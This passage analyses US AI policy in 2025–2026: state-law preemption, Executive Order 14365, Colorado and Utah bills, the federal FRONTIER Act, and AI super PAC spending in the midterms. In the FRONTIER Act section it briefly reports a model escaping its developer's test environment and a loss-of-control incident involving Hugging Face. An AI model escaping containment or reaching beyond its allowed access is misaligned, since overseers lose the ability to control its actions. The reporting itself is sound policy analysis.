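In November Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, said that party leaders were trying to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the defence bill for 2026. Trump supported him online, writing that "overregulation by the States" threatened investment, that some states were trying to make AI "woke", and that China would "easily catch us" unless the US had a single federal standard. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the plan "a poison pill".

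Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed Democratic votes. Jonathan Walter, a policy adviser at the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, told Quinlan that nobody could argue the ban had anything to do with defence. He also noticed that few prominent Republicans were speaking up for the ban. In early December Scalise conceded that it would not be in the bill.

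### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose some of their federal broadband money, specifically whatever was left after they had paid to build networks. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

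The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) judged California the hardest hit because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. That is true by number of laws, but California can afford to lose a broadband grant and to fight the federal government in court, while a small rural state may find both much harder.

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each federal move. EPIC firmly opposes preemption, but the law is fairly clear on this point. A federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it, but an order from the president to his own staff cannot.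 Trump's request for a statute suggests that the White House knew this.

A president can sue to block a state law, but the government needs a legal argument. It can argue that the law conflicts with a federal statute, but hardly any federal statutes deal with AI. It can argue that the law burdens trade between states. That has become harder since 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Or it can argue that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. This may be the best argument against laws that require companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Elon Musk's social media company, against part of a California law that made platforms report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation.

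The funding condition has a similar weakness. Congress decides what the money is for, and the Supreme Court requires Congress to state any conditions clearly, so a state could argue that the president had added a condition of his own. But the state could go two years without the money before winning such a case, and that risk may deter legislators from passing a bill.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its framework for legislation, which recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard" but did not itself change any law. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, welcomed its urgency, according to Broadband Breakfast.

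### Colorado's AI Act

The administration attacked Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, more directly than any other state AI law. The act covered software that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using the software had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess the software's effects, tell people when it was being used, and offer a way to appeal.

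Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court. Colorado replaced it before any judge had ruled. The new version, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, mainly requires businesses to disclose their use of AI. EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for this, so it is hard to count it as a clear victory for the executive order. Polis is a Democrat who had doubts about the law when he signed it and asked the legislature to improve it. Businesses in the state had lobbied against it for two years, and legislators had already postponed its start from February to June 2026. The lawsuits gave people who wanted to weaken the law another argument shortly before it was due to take effect.

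On 1 July, seven weeks after Colorado replaced its law, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that still used the old law as its example. Under the statement, a law like that would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Trump's order had already suggested that state laws might create such a conflict if they require developers to change a model's "truthful outputs". For example, a bank's model might predict that one ethnic group will miss more loan payments, and a state might require the developer to reduce the gap. According to this argument, adjusting the scores would make them less truthful, and because federal law forbids deceiving customers, the developer could obey the state only by breaking federal law.

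This is a weak argument for overriding a whole law. A credit score is a prediction, and a company that explains how it calculates one is not obviously deceiving anybody. Federal law also forbids discrimination in lending, so the federal government sometimes requires banks to change their methods. EPIC told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final policy statement would only give the agency's opinion, which judges could reject. The argument is weaker still against laws such as SB 53, because publishing a safety plan does not change a model's outputs.

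### Utah's HB 286

The White House stopped a Utah bill without going to court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, wrote HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Like California's law, it applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest rules were for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

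These companies would have had to publish a safety plan. Any company whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was foreseeably accessible to children would also have needed a child protection plan. Developers would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue. The child protection plan was the main addition to the Californian model, and it suited a state where Republicans had already passed strict laws on children's use of social media.

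The bill cleared a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state governments, wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that its sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it. Sponsors often do this when they know the leadership will not allow a vote.

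Describing the bill as "unfixable" is hard to reconcile with Trump's executive order, which had told his advisers to leave state child-safety laws alone. The White House could have asked Fiefia to drop the frontier provisions and keep the plan for protecting children. The letter suggests that the White House objected to any state, even a friendly one, writing rules for frontier developers.

The letter had no legal force, so its influence in Utah probably came from party loyalty. Democratic governors had less reason to listen. Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the CCIA asked him to veto it, and JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July. The order and the letter therefore seem to have had the most effect in states where the administration already had political allies.

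Fiefia, who had opposed the White House over the bill, defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary on 23 June by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result shows that a Republican could defy the administration on AI and still win easily among Republican voters. Because many things affect a primary, it does not show that Utah Republicans wanted HB 286. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027, when he will be a member of the state Senate, where it failed.

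### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, published the main attempt at a federal law, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covered incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification of companies' safety work.

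In return, the draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated the use of AI. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

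The line between developing a model and using it is also not always clear. A law against discriminatory hiring tools regulates use, but a developer may have to train its tool differently to comply. A company accused of breaking such a law could argue that the state was really regulating development. On 16 June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned Congress that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court.

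Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its preemption provisions. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

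### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. It kept the frontier safety rules and divided developers into tiers. Developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tier below.

| Developer | Who belongs | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
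| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; report risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Give a federally licensed verifier continuing access to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

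The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a far lower revenue threshold for large developers than the $500 million a year in the state laws. It would therefore cover some laboratories that spend heavily but sell little, though not one with no sales. The bill lets officials raise the compute and revenue thresholds but never lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

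In one respect the bill goes further than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed as too strict, because it would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development or use. The secretary could do so for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and for 90 days at a time after a fuller finding. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. Before a final order, a company could challenge the suspension in court only on constitutional grounds, though it could demand a hearing at the Commerce Department. The bill would also forbid the president to restrict a model because of such a risk by any other route. Anyone worried about political interference would probably welcome that limit, but worry about letting a cabinet member suspend a model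 for 45 days with so little supervision by judges.

The bill's definition of a serious incident includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. That would probably cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law did not. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, referred to a model that had escaped its developer's test environment that week and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

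The new preemption clause is narrower than the one in June. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: telling the public about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchasing. A supporter, Nat Purser, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the new clause has no end date, whereas the June clause would have expired after three years. Fiefia complained that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith reports this as a comment on the FRONTIER Act, but it was about the June draft, and it applies with more force to a ban with no end date.

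The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing state laws would remain in force, but the sponsors evidently meant to override them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

Read literally, the clause also doesn't cover a duty to be able to shut a model down or a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. It would therefore stop California from enforcing its mild 2025 law but not from passing the harshest parts of the bill Newsom vetoed. A court might still find that such a law conflicted with the rest of the federal scheme.

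### What a floor would change in Illinois

Trahan proposed a different clause on 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. It uses floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

Illinois' SB 315 is the strictest of the three state laws and the only one that requires audits. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could not enforce its rules on safety plans, audits or incident reports. Its attorney general could request the federal reports and sue companies under the federal law, but the legislature could not add to that law's requirements. The state's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside those three areas.

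Under a federal floor, Illinois could keep its 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that endanger lives if the federal deadline were longer, and could later require audits twice a year. But the FRONTIER Act would require a laboratory that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years to publish a safety framework, and Illinois' law would not. Someone must therefore decide whether "more protective" applies to a law as a whole or to each rule separately. Comparing rule by rule seems more sensible, since Illinois could then keep its faster deadline without exempting that laboratory from the federal duties. However, companies would still have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules, which they wanted preemption to end.

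Schruers defended a single standard at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He said the goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. His example of conflict was laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. This is a better example than any in the CCIA's $600 billion estimate, but it concerns online safety, and the three frontier laws are deliberately similar. Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts under the ordinary rules, without a special preemption clause.

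Fiefia suggested that states keep regulating children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That would give the federal government most of what his own bill covers, so his position is closer to Obernolte's than it first appears. They differ mainly over whether states should have to stop regulating those risks before Congress has shown that its rules work.

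### Where the bills stand

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan has released a summary of her revised version but not the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the revised version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

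She can probably do that in a House with a Democratic majority. The Senate is harder because Democrats will have 56 seats and need 60 votes to end debate. Trump would also have to sign the bill. Preemption was the sponsors' main offer to Republicans and the industry in exchange for audits and penalties. A floor removes most of that offer, which makes the bill more attractive to opponents of the June draft but gives the others less reason to vote for it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier safety rules in both parties but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but doubted it would go very far.

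Negotiations over the annual defence bill again include a dispute about AI, this time over exports. Lau and colleagues describe proposals to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both want chip restrictions in the final text.

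## Election money: Leading the Future, Public First and the 2026 midterms

Two rival networks of super PACs spent 2026 trying to influence the November elections to Congress, which must pass any federal law on frontier models. Leading the Future, which gets most of its known money from technology investors and from OpenAI's president and his wife, wants light federal rules that preempt state laws. Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, wants stricter rules and opposes preemption. Together they spent more on a Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race.

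### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC*.

A few donors build a fund that hardly any candidate could match, then spend it through two affiliated committees, one for Republicans and one for Democrats, so that the industry has allies whichever party wins. The advertisements discuss whatever moves voters in a particular district and seldom mention the industry. Much of the money helps candidates who would probably win anyway, which earns some goodwill and raises the group's success rate. The group also spends heavily against a few prominent critics as a warning to others. Fairshake spent $10 million campaigning against Katie Porter and later spent $40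 million helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, who led the Senate Banking Committee.

A group does not have to spend $10 million against each of the 535 members of Congress, which would cost more than $5 billion, if every member thinks they might be next. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Los Angeles Times in February 2026 that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

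The threat works best when voters have no strong views on the subject, because a politician can then give in without losing their support. Voters probably had no strong views on cryptocurrency in 2024, but that was much less true of AI by November 2026, when two-thirds of voters in an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Smaller donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

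Two political consultants run the Leading the Future network, the Republican Zac Moffatt and the Democrat Josh Vlasto, who also worked for Fairshake. The main super PAC passes the money it raises to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, while a nonprofit called Build American AI runs advertisements about policy (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

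The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says it supports politicians who want "a smart national regulatory framework for AI". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes the group as opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The network has mostly used "national framework" to mean one that replaces state laws. Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in 2025, and Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky whom the group supported, said he wanted to stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules.

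A forum post, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, found that most advertisements from the AI groups on both sides did not mention AI and dealt with subjects such as healthcare and corruption. In Texas, for example, American Mission spent nearly $750,000 supporting Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer, calling him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

The network also put AI policy ahead of old alliances. It supported Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, even though Fairshake, a group with several of the same donors, had spent $2.3 million helping her opponent in 2024.

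### OpenAI's part in it

OpenAI says that it has never funded Leading the Future and that the Brockmans gave their own money. OpenAI's connection to the group is closer than this suggests, though nobody has shown that the company paid for anything.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the people who advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it, and neither organisation denied this when asked. Lehane has since said he has no current role in the network and dislikes some of its tactics.

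In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote to Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have meant Brockman's gift when he wrote "OpenAI", so his messages are weak evidence that the company paid. They do suggest that Leamer, a senior figure in the network, thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

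OpenAI's employees were unhappy about the connection and pressed Lehane on it at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June the company said in a post that no outside political group spoke for it, and that groups working on AI policy should not use fake grassroots campaigns. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had been running anonymous accounts on X.

OpenAI was by then supporting some state laws, and Leading the Future's public positions moved the same way. Build American AI endorsed Illinois' SB 315 after the legislature had passed it. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, although it had spent millions against the law's sponsor. Another group with money from Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both bills, so the change probably reflected OpenAI's position more than the investors'. But endorsing a bill that has already passed takes little commitment. In October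 the network was still spending money on candidates who opposed strict rules, while OpenAI was asking Congress to pass mandatory ones.

### Public First, Guardrails Alliance and Meta

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" because its attempt to repeat the crypto campaign forced supporters of regulation to respond. Public First copied its rival's structure, with a nonprofit called Public First Action, a committee for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values). According to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*, the network's launch statement listed its aims as transparency, oversight of risks and protection of the public.

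Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and had given at least $40 million by October. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its own money from being spent on elections. That money can still help campaigns indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Nonprofits do not have to name their donors, so voters could not tell who had paid for Public First's early advertisements.

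Guardrails Alliance joined in June 2026. It is funded by AI industry workers and by unions of teachers and professors, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). It wants to "make AI money politically toxic" and mainly attacks candidates it considers too friendly to the industry. It objects to who controls AI more than to the technology itself, so it is only loosely part of the safety movement. Tomorrow Together, led by a former Kamala Harris campaign staffer, does similar work.

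Meta planned to spend on elections in the states, which have passed most AI laws. It announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project. Together these sums exceed what either large network says it spent on the midterms, but totals for congressional races do not include them.

### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, was an obvious person to make an example of. He was running for an open House seat in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the winner of the party's June primary was almost certain to be elected.

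By February Think Big had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against Bores. It attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. In one message it told voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supported the deportations, had donated to Leading the Future.

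The campaign's message to Democratic voters in Manhattan was about immigration, but politicians elsewhere knew that the AI industry was targeting Bores for regulating it. Bores thought the industry's openness about this helped him, because he could tell voters that AI investors were afraid of him.

Bores's supporters eventually spent far more than his opponents. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Anthropic employees had also given $168,500 directly to his campaign by February.

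Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly. Leading the Future achieved its immediate aim, but it is hard to say how much its money contributed. Lasher had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, for whom he had once worked. Bores's side also had nearly twice as much money and still lost, so money alone cannot explain the result. Leading the Future's attacks may still have done lasting damage, because they began months earlier, before Public First had spent anything on candidates, and concerned a subject that mattered a great deal to Democrats. Public First's millions might then have repaired only some of that damage. They may also have made Bores look like one AI company's candidate, which would have been awkward because he was campaigning against money from another.

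Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so although the investors kept one critic out of Congress, the district will probably still have a representative who favours regulation.

The network lost donors after the victory. The Brockmans backed out of giving a planned second $25 million. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, links their decision to a revolt by OpenAI's employees after the Bores race. In October Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

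### The November results

After the primaries, both networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated from federal records that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in the bank. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

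By the usual count, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future were elected, with two races still uncalled at the time, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. Most of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so the contested races are a better test of its influence.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All candidates supported | 41 of 48 elected (85%) | 10 of 17 elected (59%) |
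| Contested general-election races | 0 of 3, or 1 of 4 with Jared Moskowitz | About 4 of 8 |

Leading the Future's 41 wins, shown in the first row, are no evidence that it changed anything. If a committee supported 45 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and three who each had an even chance, it should expect about 44 winners out of 48 even if its money had no effect.

The second row comes from the results Gage lists. Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general-election races, and all three lost. It most heavily backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The other two were Aaron Flint in Montana and Buckhout in North Carolina. The network could fairly count Moskowitz,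 a Florida Democrat who won a close race, among its wins, but it had supported him in the primaries, with about $300,000.

Gage names nine general-election candidates backed by Public First. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco, where a Democrat was bound to do well. Of the other eight, three Democrats and one Republican won, and four Republicans lost. The winners included Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Gage does not rate how close each race was, so four wins out of eight is only an approximate record for competitive races.

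Fairshake's results show the same pattern with larger numbers. Its spokesman claimed it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races, defined as those that forecasters rated a toss-up or only leaning towards one party.

The super PACs' success rate also depends on whether one counts races or dollars. On election night, White's *Election results* reviewed the primaries for 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs had spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the money went to the winning side, because the races they spent little on were mostly easy ones.

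### Why the totals differ

Estimates of AI election money range from about $50 million to more than $180 million, mostly because people count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides |
| Over $140 million | Money that Leading the Future's network said in April it had raised |
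| At least $117 million | Spending by Leading the Future ($54 million) and Public First ($63 million), the latter by its own count |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $76 million | Money that Leading the Future's main committee had received by 14 October |
| $72.3 million | Independent spending by AI-focused super PACs in federal filings, as of 6 November |
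| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending in primaries only |

The totals a network announces usually include money from its nonprofit, which does not report its donors to the federal election authorities. They sometimes also include money that has been promised but not paid. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes Leading the Future's $140 million as money raised, while NDTV Profit describes it as money committed. Donors can back out of a commitment, as the Brockmans did. For 2025, Leading the Future claimed $125 million, but its main committee reported $50.3 million in its filing.

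Federal filings are more reliable. Leading the Future's main committee reported paying out about $52 million by 14 October, including $47 million to other committees, and reported no direct spending on candidates. But adding those transfers to what the other committees then spent on advertisements would count the same money twice, as Libnanews explains.

The trackers' totals differ partly because they count different committees and races. Transformer's tracker follows a selected list of committees in federal elections, according to *About This Tracker*. It would therefore miss the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Figures also vary for a single race. The federal record showed $3.2 million for Graham shortly after the election, while NDTV Profit gave more than $4.1 million and other reports gave $4.8 million.

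All these totals date from before 3 December, when committees had to file their reports on the last weeks of the campaign. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) updated the largest donors' totals from these filings and found that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given another $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, late in the campaign. That money isn't in the AI totals either, although it came from the same donors.

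### Did the money change votes?

Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate, mainly because voters were unhappy with the economy and Trump. In the contested general-election races, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, while Leading the Future's one Democrat won and its three Republicans lost. The networks took opposite sides in Florida's 25th district, where Moskowitz, the Democrat the industry had supported, beat the Republican supported by the safety network.

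Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the Republicans his side backed also did badly, which is hard to explain if voters were choosing candidates by their views on AI. All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, but four were Republicans, so the national swing to the Democrats could explain their defeats. It can't explain the defeat of the fifth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, though one race is very little evidence.

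Larger sums made no visible difference. Elon Musk gave $486 million, and only two of the 40 candidates he supported with at least $100,000 won. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters choose among members of the same party and often know little about them. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's AI commission in the House, narrowly beat a progressive challenger in March after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. Her race is one of the likelier places for election money to have changed who sits in Congress. Leading the Future had mixed results in similar races. In Illinois, it backed Melissa Bean, who won her Democratic primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. Transformer (2026) lists both races among those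 that had drawn the most AI money by April.

### Did it change politicians' behaviour?

A super PAC that elects nobody can still succeed if legislators avoid provoking it. This effect is hard to measure, because politicians who drop a bill out of fear rarely say so. In *The Flood*, Leicht wrote in mid-2026 that heavy industry spending had led some candidates to stop talking about AI altogether. He gives no examples, but the Fairshake model aims for this reaction.

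Most of the public evidence suggests the opposite. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act the month after Bores's defeat. Dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against technology companies. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the incoming majority wants to act on AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters".

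Politicians who had the industry's help did not always agree with it on regulation. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the group's position, but he may already have held that view.

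Still, Leading the Future does not need a majority to stop a bill or weaken it before it passes. Hunt pointed out after the election that a law on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans will still have enough seats to block one. Friendly senators from safe states may therefore help the network more than its record in contested races suggests.

Supporters of regulation may have changed one legislator's behaviour. Trahan switched to supporting floor preemption five months after they ran advertisements in her home state. But her party had just won both houses, so she also had less need to compromise.

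### The resistance it provoked

Leading the Future's clearest effect was to create organised opponents. Carson says he entered the fight because of it, and Guardrails Alliance exists to counter it. By Gage's figures, AI-focused committees that favour regulation spent $44.4 million on federal races, against $27.9 million from the industry side. The safety movement had hardly any money in elections before 2025, and it seems to have raised more in response to Andreessen and his partners.

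The donors' other gifts also undermined the network's claim not to favour either party. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans. The network's use of one committee for each party was meant to give the industry allies in any Congress. Instead, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests for the paper.

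The Democratic Party has since made it riskier for candidates to benefit from such money. A rule presented in November bars candidates for the party's 2028 presidential nomination from its official debates unless they are ready to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs and nonprofits run for them or against their rivals. The rule applies to outside groups in general and cannot stop them from running the advertisements.

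### The safety side's dependence on Anthropic

In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counts Anthropic's gifts together with those of Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, and does not treat Public First as a counterweight to the industry. It argues that whichever network wins, a handful of companies and rich people are deciding how Congress will regulate them, while everyone else has little say.

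This is a serious objection. Anthropic, like OpenAI, would probably find new rules cheaper to follow than less careful rivals would, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its defenders can answer that it supports laws with audits and penalties that would apply to itself, and that safety advocates could not have matched the investors' money without an equally rich donor. These points answer the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of dependence, because if Anthropic changed its mind about a bill, as it did about pausing, Public First would have to choose between its largest known donor and its stated aims.

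Leicht, who wants more spending on AI safety, worries about concentration for a different reason. Most of the money goes through a few organisations that use the same tactics and reject any deal that includes preemption. He thinks the Great American AI Act offered real gains for safety, and that the advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a vigil for dead children, discouraged other politicians from proposing compromises. Carson's allies would reply that waiting produced a better offer in November. The offer was better, though no one yet knows whether it can pass.

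The imbalance may soon grow. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to go public, which will make many of their employees very rich. A good number of them care about safety and will want to spend money on politics, but they now have only a few groups to give it to.

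## The White House and the safety movement, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's first donation to Public First, in February 2026, set it against many of the president's allies, but its quarrel with the administration had begun four months earlier.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared current AI systems to a mysterious creature and warned against mistaking them for simple machines.

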